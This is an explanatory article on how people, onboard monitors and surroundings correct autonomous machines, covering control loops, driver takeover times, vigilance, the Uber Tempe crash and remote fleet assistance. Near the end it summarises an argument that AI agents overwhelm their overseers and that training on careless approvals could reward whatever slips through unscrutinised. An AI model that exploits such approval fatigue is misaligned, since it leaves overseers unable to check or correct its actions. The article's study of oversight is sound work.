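# Human-in-the-Loop, System-in-the-Loop and Environment-in-the-Loop Control of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems

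## What a feedback loop is and where people, machines and surroundings enter it

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that computers sense and control, such as a car, an aircraft, a train, a robot arm or a power plant. It is autonomous to the extent that it chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person. It uses feedback by measuring the results of its actions and adjusting the next action accordingly. The adjustment that keeps it safe can come from a person (human-in-the-loop control), from equipment in the machine that checks the machine's own behaviour (system-in-the-loop control), or from the surroundings (environment-in-the-loop control), as when a roadside transmitter reports ice and the car lowers its top speed. Most real machines combine these kinds of control.

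### One loop in an ordinary car

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver sets. A sensor measures the car's speed. A computer subtracts the measurement from the set speed, and the difference, which engineers call the error, determines how far to open the throttle. The car speeds up or slows down, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats.

In the standard terms, as defined in lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the plant is the system under control (here the car), the sensor measures the quantity of interest, the actuator acts on the plant (here the throttle), and the controller turns sensor signals into commands for the actuator. The environment is everything that affects the car but is not commanded by the controller, such as hills, wind, the road surface and other drivers. The reference is the set speed, which comes from outside the loop.

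A designer could do without the sensor, work out once which throttle opening gives 100 km/h, and leave it there. This is open-loop control. Another set of University of Illinois slides explains why it performs poorly: hills and wind disturb the car, its mass is uncertain, and models of engines and tyres are imprecise. Feedback makes up for much of that ignorance, and a little algebra shows how much. Suppose the controller multiplies the error by C, and each unit of throttle command adds P units of speed. If R is the set speed and Y the actual speed, then Y = PC(R − Y), which rearranges to

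Y = R × PC/(1 + PC).

By the same reasoning, a disturbance that would change the speed of an uncontrolled car by D changes the speed of the controlled one by only D/(1 + PC). If PC = 9, a controlled car set to 100 km/h settles at 90 km/h, and a hill that would slow an uncontrolled car by 20 km/h slows it by 2 km/h. If PC = 99, the car settles at 99 km/h and the same hill slows it by 0.2 km/h. To remove the remaining error, designers add a term that accumulates error over time. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook, calls this integral action.

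Delay limits how large a designer can make C. Suppose a cruise control corrects once a second, and each time removes all of the error it measured one second earlier. A gust leaves the car 1 km/h too slow. The first correction uses a reading from before the gust, so nothing changes. The second removes the error. The third removes it again, because the delayed reading still shows a slow car, and now the car is 1 km/h too fast. The error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on indefinitely. If the controller removes only half the measured error each time, the swings die out, but the car takes longer to recover. A loop with a long delay therefore has to correct gently or it risks making the error worse, whether the delay comes from a radio link, a slow computer or a tired driver.

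The word "environment" means different things in control engineering and reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement-learning researchers use it for what control engineers call the plant. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) matches plant with environment, controller with agent, and control law with policy. In a reinforcement-learning paper on flight control, the "environment" can therefore include the aircraft itself. For a control engineer, the aircraft is the plant and the weather is the environment, and this is the distinction that matters for identifying where a correction comes from.

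Cruise control is a small cyber-physical system. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term around 2006, and describes systems in which computers monitor and control physical processes, usually with feedback, so that each side affects the other. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, treats timing as a central concern of the architecture. A designer may have to guarantee a maximum interval between a sensor registering an event and the data becoming available. A one-second delay is a nuisance in an office program but may make a brake command useless. The framework also notes that the environment usually includes people, who may control the system or share control of it, use it, consume its output, or be what it measures and acts upon. A pedestrian in front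 of an automated car is in that last position and has no say in how the car is controlled.

### Where the correction comes from

We can classify designs by what changes the machine's action when its ordinary controller would otherwise do something unsafe or unsuitable. Asking only where the correction comes from is too vague, because every feedback loop corrects errors.

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must make a decision after the machine takes measurements and before it acts. For example, a car may propose a lane change, but it does not start the change until the driver confirms. In a system-in-the-loop design, the machine monitors its own state and corrects or overrides its own commands. For example, an automatic brake cancels the throttle when a collision is imminent. In an environment-in-the-loop design, measured conditions, infrastructure or outside services change or limit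 what the machine may do while it runs. For example, a car lowers its maximum permitted speed when a road operator broadcasts a fog warning.

The last two can be hard to tell apart, since the automatic brake also senses the outside world. A machine's state includes its position relative to other things, so a brake that reacts to the shrinking gap ahead is still the machine correcting itself. The fog warning instead changes the limits within which the car's controller works, perhaps long before any particular command has become dangerous. Some devices will straddle any line between the two. A camera on the car that detects rain and lowers the speed limit is part of the machine, but by this test it belongs with the environment, because the rain sets the limit.

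These are working definitions, and the three terms do not form a standard taxonomy. "Human-in-the-loop" is long established but has several meanings, while "system-in-the-loop" and "environment-in-the-loop" have no settled meaning as names for control designs. Engineers also use "in the loop" for ways of testing. *Closed-Loop Testing* (Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona, 2019) uses it for a family of methods in which the output of a model, a program or a device feeds back into a simulated environment. In ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, "human-in-the-loop" means training people on simulators, such as a flight simulator, or using simulation to evaluate how they perform. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) extends the phrase to the public's role in settling which values an algorithm should serve. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a paper describes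 a safeguard in an operating machine, and need to check what feeds back into what.

One system can combine these designs. In the F-16 fighter, the pilot flies the aircraft while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) tracks its state relative to the ground and takes over when a crash is near. Hobbs and Li count 13 pilots saved by the system. Here the machine corrects the person, which reverses the usual picture of a human guarding against a faulty computer. If an outside authority can also close the airspace during the flight, the surroundings play a part in the control as well.

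### In, on and out of the loop

The human role needs finer distinctions because it matters whether the machine waits for a person. Hobbs and Li give the usual three categories for aerospace. With a human in the loop, the machine takes only actions that a person has approved. This suits discrete decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the machine acts independently while a person receives status updates and provides guidance. This suits cases where human decisions may come too slowly or where individual decisions don't need approval. With a human out of the loop, the machine may start from a person's initial guidance but otherwise acts alone, which may be necessary when regular communication is impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons in nearly the same way, into those that need a human command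 to use force, those a human can override, and those that need no human input.

This scheme fits cars less well. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) reports the work of a group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan who at first disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. They settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors while automation steers is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if they are steering by hand. The weapons definition would put a driver who steers without monitoring in the loop, because the car moves only on their commands.

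Researchers also disagree about whether the categories are sharp. Merat and colleagues treat them as levels of engagement along a continuum. If an automated system steers but passes continuous forces to the driver's hands through the wheel, the driver remains partly in the steering loop. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), as summarised in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), treats the difference as one of kind. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without them. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process runs by default and they can prevent, modify or override its output. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper is a form of being *on* the loop, although "in the loop" is commonly treated as the stronger safeguard.

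The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Baum and Laux classify how a system is designed, while Merat and colleagues classify what a driver is actually doing. A carmaker can design a car for a driver who stays on the loop as a supervisor, but the actual driver may spend the journey out of the loop. Human Rights Watch similarly counts some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because it considers the supervision too limited to matter. A diagram that includes a person is therefore weak evidence of human control, which also depends on whether that person is watching, understands what is happening and has time to act.

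The phrase "human in the loop" is also confusing because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's input helps to train the model. Someone who labels photographs of pedestrians is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense and may improve the next version of a car's software, but they cannot stop a car that is already on the road.

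Engineers call most human involvement with autonomous machines supervisory control, an older and more exact term. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, defined it as an arrangement in which one or more people are, in words that Rahwan quotes, "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". The computer itself closes the control loop, acting on the physical process through its own actuators. The person sets goals and steps in from time to time, while the fast loop runs without them. In one common form, the machine carries on by itself until the supervisor changes something. In another, it accepts an instruction, carries it out, reports and waits for the next.

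Supervisory control also works well over slow communication links. If an operator steers a distant robot directly over a link with a two-second lag, the lag is part of the steering loop and can cause the kind of oscillation described above. If the operator instead tells the robot to drive to a certain rock, the robot steers using its own sensors, with almost no delay. The lag then affects only how quickly the operator can give instructions and check results.

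Much the same separation exists within a single driver. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three nested loops. Drivers steer and brake over milliseconds to seconds, plan and carry out manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigate over minutes to hours. The loops depend on one another, since a missed exit changes the route and a new route changes which lane to be in. A person can still have a different role in each, so a claim that a human is "in the loop" has to specify which loop. For example, someone who chooses the destination, watches over the lane changes and leaves the steering entirely to the machine is in the navigation loop, on the manoeuvring loop and out of the steering loop.

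Rahwan observes that, besides catching mistakes, a human in the loop provides someone accountable when the system misbehaves, and that the loop may be tight, as for a drone operator, or very slow, as for programmers who develop an autonomous vehicle over years. A supervisor who has no time to prevent an accident can still be blamed for it.

### Why delay matters

How much time a correction needs is a matter of arithmetic. A car travelling at speed v meets an obstacle. Some time t passes before the brakes act, and in that time the car covers a distance vt at full speed. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). The distance it needs is

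d = vt + v²/(2a).

The delay t is the total time taken to detect the obstacle, recognise it, decide what to do, move a foot or send a signal, and build up pressure in the brakes.

In this example, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) can brake at 6 m/s², and an obstacle first comes into view 80 m ahead. In the first case, a person responds with a total delay of 2.5 seconds. In the second, an onboard monitor responds with a total delay of 0.3 seconds. Both delays are illustrative, and real takeover times vary with the driver and the situation. In the third case, the person has the same 2.5-second delay, but a roadside warning has already slowed the car to 10 m/s (36 km/h).

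| Who corrects | Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 25 m/s | 2.5 s | 62.5 m | 52.1 m | 114.6 m | Collision |
| Onboard monitor | 25 m/s | 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 52.1 m | 59.6 m | Stops about 20 m short |
| Person, after a roadside warning | 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 25.0 m | 8.3 m | 33.3 m | Stops about 47 m short |

For the driver in the first row, only 17.5 m remain when the brakes begin to act, and the car strikes the obstacle at about 20 m/s (73 km/h). Only extraordinary brakes could prevent this collision, because the car covers more than half of its total stopping distance before braking starts. At the same initial speed, the longest delay that still avoids a collision is about 1.1 seconds. A design that relies on a supervisor who needs longer than that has no effective human correction for this hazard, regardless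 of the instructions in the manual.

In the third row, the roadside warning lowers the car's speed beforehand and leaves the person's reaction time unchanged. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 25 to 10 m/s cuts it by a factor of more than six, and the person's slow reaction becomes adequate. But the warning has to arrive early. Slowing from 25 to 10 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 131 m, so for the car to be down to 10 m/s when the obstacle comes into view, it must begin to slow more than 200 m away from it. The obstacle is still out of view at that point, so no sensor on the car could have prompted the slowing by seeing it.

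The example favors the onboard monitor because it assumes the car can brake hard. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², the monitor still reacts in 0.3 seconds, but the car needs about 164 m to stop and hits the obstacle. A driver whom the roadside warning has already slowed to 10 m/s needs 50 m on the same ice and stops in time. Reaction speed therefore cannot be the only measure of a design. Four questions allow a fairer comparison.

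1. **How fast is the correction?** The relevant figure is the delay of the whole chain set against the time that the hazard allows. A warning that takes several seconds to reach the car can still be early enough if the hazard is a kilometre off.

2. **What can it observe?** The monitor on ice had a clear view of the obstacle and no knowledge of the grip available. A road operator may know about ice beyond the next bend and nothing about a child stepping off the kerb. A person may understand that a police officer's wave means "go round", which a sensor could register without the car's software making sense of it.

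3. **What may it command?** Authority can be broad or very narrow. Auto GCAS may take an F-16 away from its pilot, but only to roll the wings level and pull up. A roadside service might be allowed to lower a car's speed limit without being able to touch its brakes. A remote operator might only be able to suggest a route.

4. **How does it fail?** A person's attention drifts, often with no outward sign. A monitor can miss an obstacle, or brake hard for one that is not there and invite a collision from behind. A roadside service can fall silent, and unless it also sends regular messages to confirm that it is working, a car receives exactly the same signal from a broken transmitter as from a clear road.

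## How a person supervises or steers an automated system

A person can be part of a control loop without supervising anything. Samad (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, sorts applications in aerospace, buildings, healthcare, cars and other sectors into four arrangements, and the person's job differs between them.

An automated insulin pump measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose, even while the patient sleeps. Because the pump controls the patient's body, this arrangement is called human-in-the-plant. A pilot who reads the instruments and moves the stick does the controller's work, so that arrangement is called human-in-the-controller. In a powered exoskeleton, the wearer's muscles and the machine's motors move the same leg at the same time, which is called human–machine control symbiosis. The remaining arrangement, humans-in-multiagent-loops,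 involves many people and many controllers. For example, when a grid operator raises the price of electricity, thousands of households postpone their washing, and their combined response changes the next price. Samad (2020) called this group "humans-in-control-loops" in an earlier version of the scheme, presented in *Human-in-the-Loop Control*, but that label would also fit the pilot.

The sleeping patient makes no decisions, so the pump is not a human-in-the-loop design in the sense used here. A person who steers or supervises a machine does some or all of the controller's work, and engineers have no specification for that person's behaviour. *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Munir, Stankovic and colleagues, 2013) describes three problems that follow from this. Engineers lacked a full account of the types of human-in-the-loop control. They also needed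 to extend system identification, which derives a model from recorded inputs and outputs, to describe human behaviour. The most important problem, according to the paper, was how to incorporate such a model into the formal methods of feedback control. Samad's categories are one account of the types. The modelling problems have good solutions only for some narrow tasks.

### From event to action

An automated car approaching roadworks where the lane markings disappear might sound a tone to hand control back to the driver. The driver must notice the tone, understand that the lane is closed and a lorry is alongside, decide whether to brake or merge, and then act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly the same sequence, with an extra stage in which the driver's hands and feet return to the wheel and pedals. Human-factors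 researchers use the term "situation awareness" for the product of noticing and understanding. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a 2026 meta-analysis, also includes projection, a sense of what will happen next.

The stages of a takeover overlap, and a driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver understands what is happening. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found that researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Some say it ends when the hands touch the wheel, and others say it ends at the first deliberate input, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, partly because the time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel changes little between scenarios and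 may be mostly reflex. Detecting hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that the driver is aware of the situation.

Someone who steers by hand repeats these stages continuously, each time knowing the result of the previous cycle. A supervisor may have to go through all of them without that recent knowledge. Engineers can describe manual steering well with mathematics.

### Steering as a feedback loop

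In the classic experiment, a trained participant watches a dot wander about a screen and moves a stick to bring it back to the centre. The dot shows only the error, and it moves in a way that looks random, so the participant can react but cannot anticipate. From such work in the 1960s the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed the crossover model, which Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual control cybernetics*, write as

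Hp(jω) × Hc(jω) = (ωc / jω) × e^(−jωτe).

Here Hp describes how the person turns the error into stick movements, and Hc describes how the machine turns stick movements into motion. The symbol ω is the frequency of the signal, j is the square root of −1, and dividing by jω means accumulating over time. The exponential term represents a delay of τe seconds. Together, the person and machine move the output at a speed proportional to the error τe seconds earlier, and the crossover frequency, ωc, is the constant of proportionality. If ωc is 3 per second and the dot is 1 cm off centre, the dot moves back at 3 cm per second once the delay has passed.

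The right-hand side does not describe the machine because people adapt to whatever they are steering, so that person and machine together behave in much the same way each time. If the stick sets the dot's position directly, the person has to supply the accumulation by moving the stick gradually. If the stick sets the dot's speed, the machine already accumulates, and the person only needs to respond in proportion to the error. If it sets acceleration, as a spacecraft's thrusters do, the machine accumulates twice, and the person has to compensate by responding to how fast the error is changing.

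In the model, the delay also limits how high ωc can go. Accumulation puts the response a quarter of a cycle behind the error. If the delay adds another quarter, each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way, which keeps the swing going. This happens when ωc × τe reaches π/2 (about 1.57). With an illustrative delay of 0.3 seconds, the person can raise ωc to about 5.2 per second before the loop becomes unstable. If a video link adds 0.25 seconds, the limit drops to about 2.9, and someone who was steering comfortably at 3 will make the vehicle weave more and more widely unless they correct more gently.

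Mulder and colleagues, who work in this tradition, write that its accepted models capture "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule". A driver on a real road can see a bend coming and start to turn before any error arises, which largely cancels the delay. Practised people may even carry out a learned movement with almost no feedback. Under stress, however, they can fall back to reacting to errors alone, so a driver who suddenly has to take over a car in difficulty may steer more like a novice than their experience would suggest. The standard models also assume that a person's behaviour stays constant, although Mulder and colleagues observe that the ability to adapt is often the only reason for keeping people in the loop.

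### Offering the person a choice

Another approach, from Inoue and Gupta (2018) in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, is a controller that computes a set of acceptable commands and lets people choose among them for their own reasons. It doesn't require a model of the person. Suppose a power grid needs a factory to cut its load by 10 megawatts. A weak controller allows any cut between 8 and 12 megawatts, and the factory manager picks the one that suits the shift.

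To prove stability, let u be the command that the person chooses, P(u) the plant's response to it, and w the effect of outside disturbances, so that the measured output is y = P(u) + w. The controller uses its model of the plant to compute P(u) and subtracts it from the measurement, which leaves only w. Its next recommendation therefore depends on the disturbance and the target but not on the person's last choice, so the effect of a choice cannot grow through feedback. Each choice also stays within a fixed fraction of the recommendation (20% in the factory example), so a plant that is stable by itself remains stable whatever sequence of choices people make.

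A wider set of choices lets the output stray further from its target. This loss of accuracy grows in proportion to the set's width, so a designer can decide in advance how much accuracy to trade for freedom of choice. Inoue and Gupta add an algorithm that learns from people's choices and reshapes the set towards what they prefer.

The guarantee holds only if the plant is stable without control, which excludes a robot that balances on two wheels. The controller's model must also match the plant, and people must choose quickly compared with the plant's own movements. Even then, a stable system can be unsafe, as when a car holds a steady speed towards a wall. Weak control suits situations in which every option on the list is tolerable. It does not suit an emergency takeover, where the machine has no tolerable option left and the person must deal with the whole problem at once.

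### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured such takeovers most often in cars. Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time is the interval from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

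Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In the slowest case, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and the drivers used about a third of it. Across the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Takeover time thus depends partly on how long people choose to take, and Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability from their motivation. Ability, or at least circumstance, clearly matters too. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. They took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone, although few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time.

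The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin because a few people take much longer than the rest. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) say of their own meta-analysis that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A car that allowed each of them 4.33 seconds would regularly hand control to someone who was not ready. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, about 42% of them needed longer than the average and one in twenty needed more than 7.8 seconds.

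It is also unclear how well the laboratory figures apply on the road. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Liang and colleagues compared these results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. They attribute the gap to the difference between simulators and real cars, but it could also reflect more practised drivers, or drivers who were already watching the road.

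When a car asks drivers to take over earlier, they take longer to respond but steer better and crash less. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again if the request comes too early, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the particular situation and add a buffer. To do so, the car would have to monitor the driver and estimate how soon it will reach its own limits. If the car has not detected a hazard, it sends no request, and the driver has to notice the hazard unaided.

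### Attention and the automation conundrum

People are bad at noticing rare events unaided. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional irregular movements, and they caught fewer as the session went on. This effect is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review of the first 75 years of research on it, defines it as a decline in the probability of detecting brief targets as time on task increases. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) reports that the decline appears regardless of expertise or motivation, even among military personnel and experienced meditators.

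Watchers may be losing their ability to tell an irregular movement from a normal one, or they may be growing more reluctant to report what they see. False alarms help to separate the two, since a reluctant watcher makes fewer of them. According to *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to make this distinction, and the paper proposes a task designed to fix this. The distinction matters to designers because changing the instructions might make watchers less reluctant but would do little to restore their ability to spot irregular movements.

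In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) describes a general finding that she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. Operators come to trust the machine and pay less attention, its displays may leave out cues they used to get from doing the task, and watching a task engages the mind less than doing it.

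Endsley cites Californian test reports for 2017, in which Mercedes-Benz's test cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements, when control passes from the automation to the driver, and Waymo's averaged 5,596 miles. At 30 miles an hour, the Mercedes-Benz driver would take over every nine minutes on average, and the Waymo driver every 187 hours, which is more than a month of full-time work.

Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can still be safer overall. In an invented example, a machine needs rescuing once in 100 hours and its supervisor succeeds nine times in ten, so one failure gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the machine until it needs rescuing only once in 10,000 hours. The supervisor, now out of practice, succeeds only half the time, so one failure gets through every 20,000 hours, which is 20 times better. But an engineer who assumed the supervisor would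 still catch nine in ten would predict one failure in 100,000 hours, five times too optimistic. In practice, the success rate of a supervisor who has seen nothing go wrong for a month is very hard to measure.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel as backup. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

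| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 km/h | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object, stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
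| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car withholds emergency braking for one second, with no alert |
| About 1 | – | Bicycle, in the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
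| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software could not predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because the engineers had not programmed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, the car was about 22 m from her when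 the pause began and covered nearly 19 m of that during the pause. Tempe police judged that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which in theory would have stopped it in about 21 m. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but far more slowly.

All of this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In that last second she noticed, understood, decided and began to steer, faster than almost any average in the meta-analysis. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to use, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

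The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience as factors. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed footage from the camera pointed at the operator. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own software drove, without replacing all their functions. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but had no effective way to ensure that they did.

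The operator was physically able to intervene but did not notice the danger in time. Decades of vigilance research would have predicted trouble at this stage. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems available. It also changed the software to retain an object's history and to brake to reduce the impact of unavoidable collisions.

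### Is the oversight real?

Some critics think the phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public more than it protects them. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare its use to greenwashing. They distinguish a control loop, in which a person's instructions change what the machine does, from an information loop, in which a person is only told what is happening. They argue that most AI systems that sort claims or score applicants have no control loop, and that talk of a human in the loop hides how little that person may do.

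By this standard the Tempe operator was in a genuine control loop, because one touch of the brake would have switched the software off. Wilson and colleagues use a robot under supervisory control as their example of a real human-in-the-loop system, so their objection to the metaphor does not apply to cars and aircraft. However, they also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination performed worse on decision tasks and when the AI was the stronger partner, but better when the person was stronger.

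Those studies concern decision systems, but few supervisors of a moving car have time to deliberate. Matching the better partner is also a demanding standard. Still, the pattern suggests that a supervisor's interventions should help on balance while the machine drives worse than the supervisor. Once the machine drives better, some of those interventions may be mistakes, and the supervisor will by then be badly out of practice.

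Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think much of the confusion comes from not asking who makes the decision. They call a system human-in-the-loop if the AI decides and people correct or advise it, and AI-in-the-loop if a person decides and the AI assists. This reference uses "human-in-the-loop" for a design in which the machine must wait for a person's decision, which they would often class as AI-in-the-loop. They consider route planning a task to automate, and driving in dense city traffic a task for a human driver assisted by collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control.

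What engineers should test depends on whether the AI or a person makes the decisions. Engineers usually measure the AI's accuracy when it decides. For systems in which a person decides, Natarajan and colleagues want them to measure the outcome of the whole task and remove components one at a time to see what each contributes. In a supervised car, the same test would compare accident rates with and without the supervisor. If the rate would stay the same without the supervisor, the oversight exists in name only.

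Swapping the roles also avoids the vigilance problem, because steering keeps the driver engaged and the automatic brake can monitor continuously without fatigue. However, someone still has to drive, which the automation was meant to make unnecessary.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the most pessimistic case. It argues that overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, "degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can check them and keeps asking for permission, so the user begins to approve without reading, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work and loses the skill to judge it. Developers may make matters worse by training the next version on those approvals, which rewards whatever people let through without scrutiny. The failure of oversight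 would then shape the system itself, which did not happen in Tempe.

Much of this argument rests on research from aviation and other older kinds of automation, so it applies to physical machines at least as well as to software. The newer evidence is more limited. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help, and neither measures how often a supervisor misses a dangerous action. The claim about training on careless approvals describes a risk, and the paper does not show that it has happened. For physical machines, the closest parallel is probably a remote operator who approves plans for one vehicle after another.

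### What design and training can repair

The same paper argues that organisations can slow or reverse this decline. They can have supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, practise the task without help, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. They can also plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches, which is one of the few direct ways to test whether oversight works. The paper concedes that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests people dislike systems that make them think harder.

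The paper also argues that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. Nor does it accept that better explanations will be enough, because tired people do not read them closely and may trust the machine more simply because it gives one.

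Endsley puts more weight on the display, which she says should clearly show the machine's current mode, the limits of its abilities, what it is doing and why, and what it will do next. She also says designers can vary the amount of automation by function and over time, so that the operator keeps enough of the task to stay engaged. The 2026 meta-analysis of 87 situation awareness studies lends this some support. Of the factors it examined, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness. Awareness had only a moderate association with performance, so a well-informed operator may still do the wrong thing.

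Whether training helps depends on what the person has to do. The meta-analysis of takeover times found that drivers were a second faster on their second attempt, so practice does improve the response to an alert. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that neither training nor willpower will prevent lapses of attention, and that designers should design systems to allow for them. This is compatible with the takeover finding because it concerns long waits without a signal. An operator who has practiced takeovers can still be inattentive when one is needed without warning.

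Timing further narrows the choice of remedies. A supervisor who approves a delivery robot's route has time to write down an independent opinion, but a test driver with five seconds needs an alert, preferably one they can hear or feel. If the car in Tempe had issued an alert when it first detected the woman, a driver with the average takeover time would have had about 2.9 seconds left to brake. The car needed only a little over two seconds to stop on that road. But the software at that point classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path, and a car that sounded an alarm for every such object would do so so often that its operator would soon stop responding.

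## How a few operators assist a large fleet remotely

A test car with its own backup driver, like the one in Tempe, needs at least as many people as an ordinary taxi. Companies that run robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, therefore have a small group of operators in an office whom the cars contact for help. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road for hours, so much of the vigilance problem disappears. But a car that needs help depends on an operator being free to respond.

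### Who may command what

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle over a radio link. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the vehicle's software keeps driving. In fleet monitoring, staff watch the status of many vehicles and may withdraw them from service, send them to a depot or dispatch a tow truck, but they do not guide individual manoeuvres.

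Remote driving puts the radio link inside the steering loop. Waymo does not let its staff steer its robotaxis remotely, but according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), the median one-way delay between staff and car is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver would see the road late by that delay, and each steering command would take as long again to reach the car. For the illustrative driver in the crossover model, this would lower the highest stable crossover frequency from about 5.2 per second to 2.6 for a driver in a US centre and 2.0 for one abroad.

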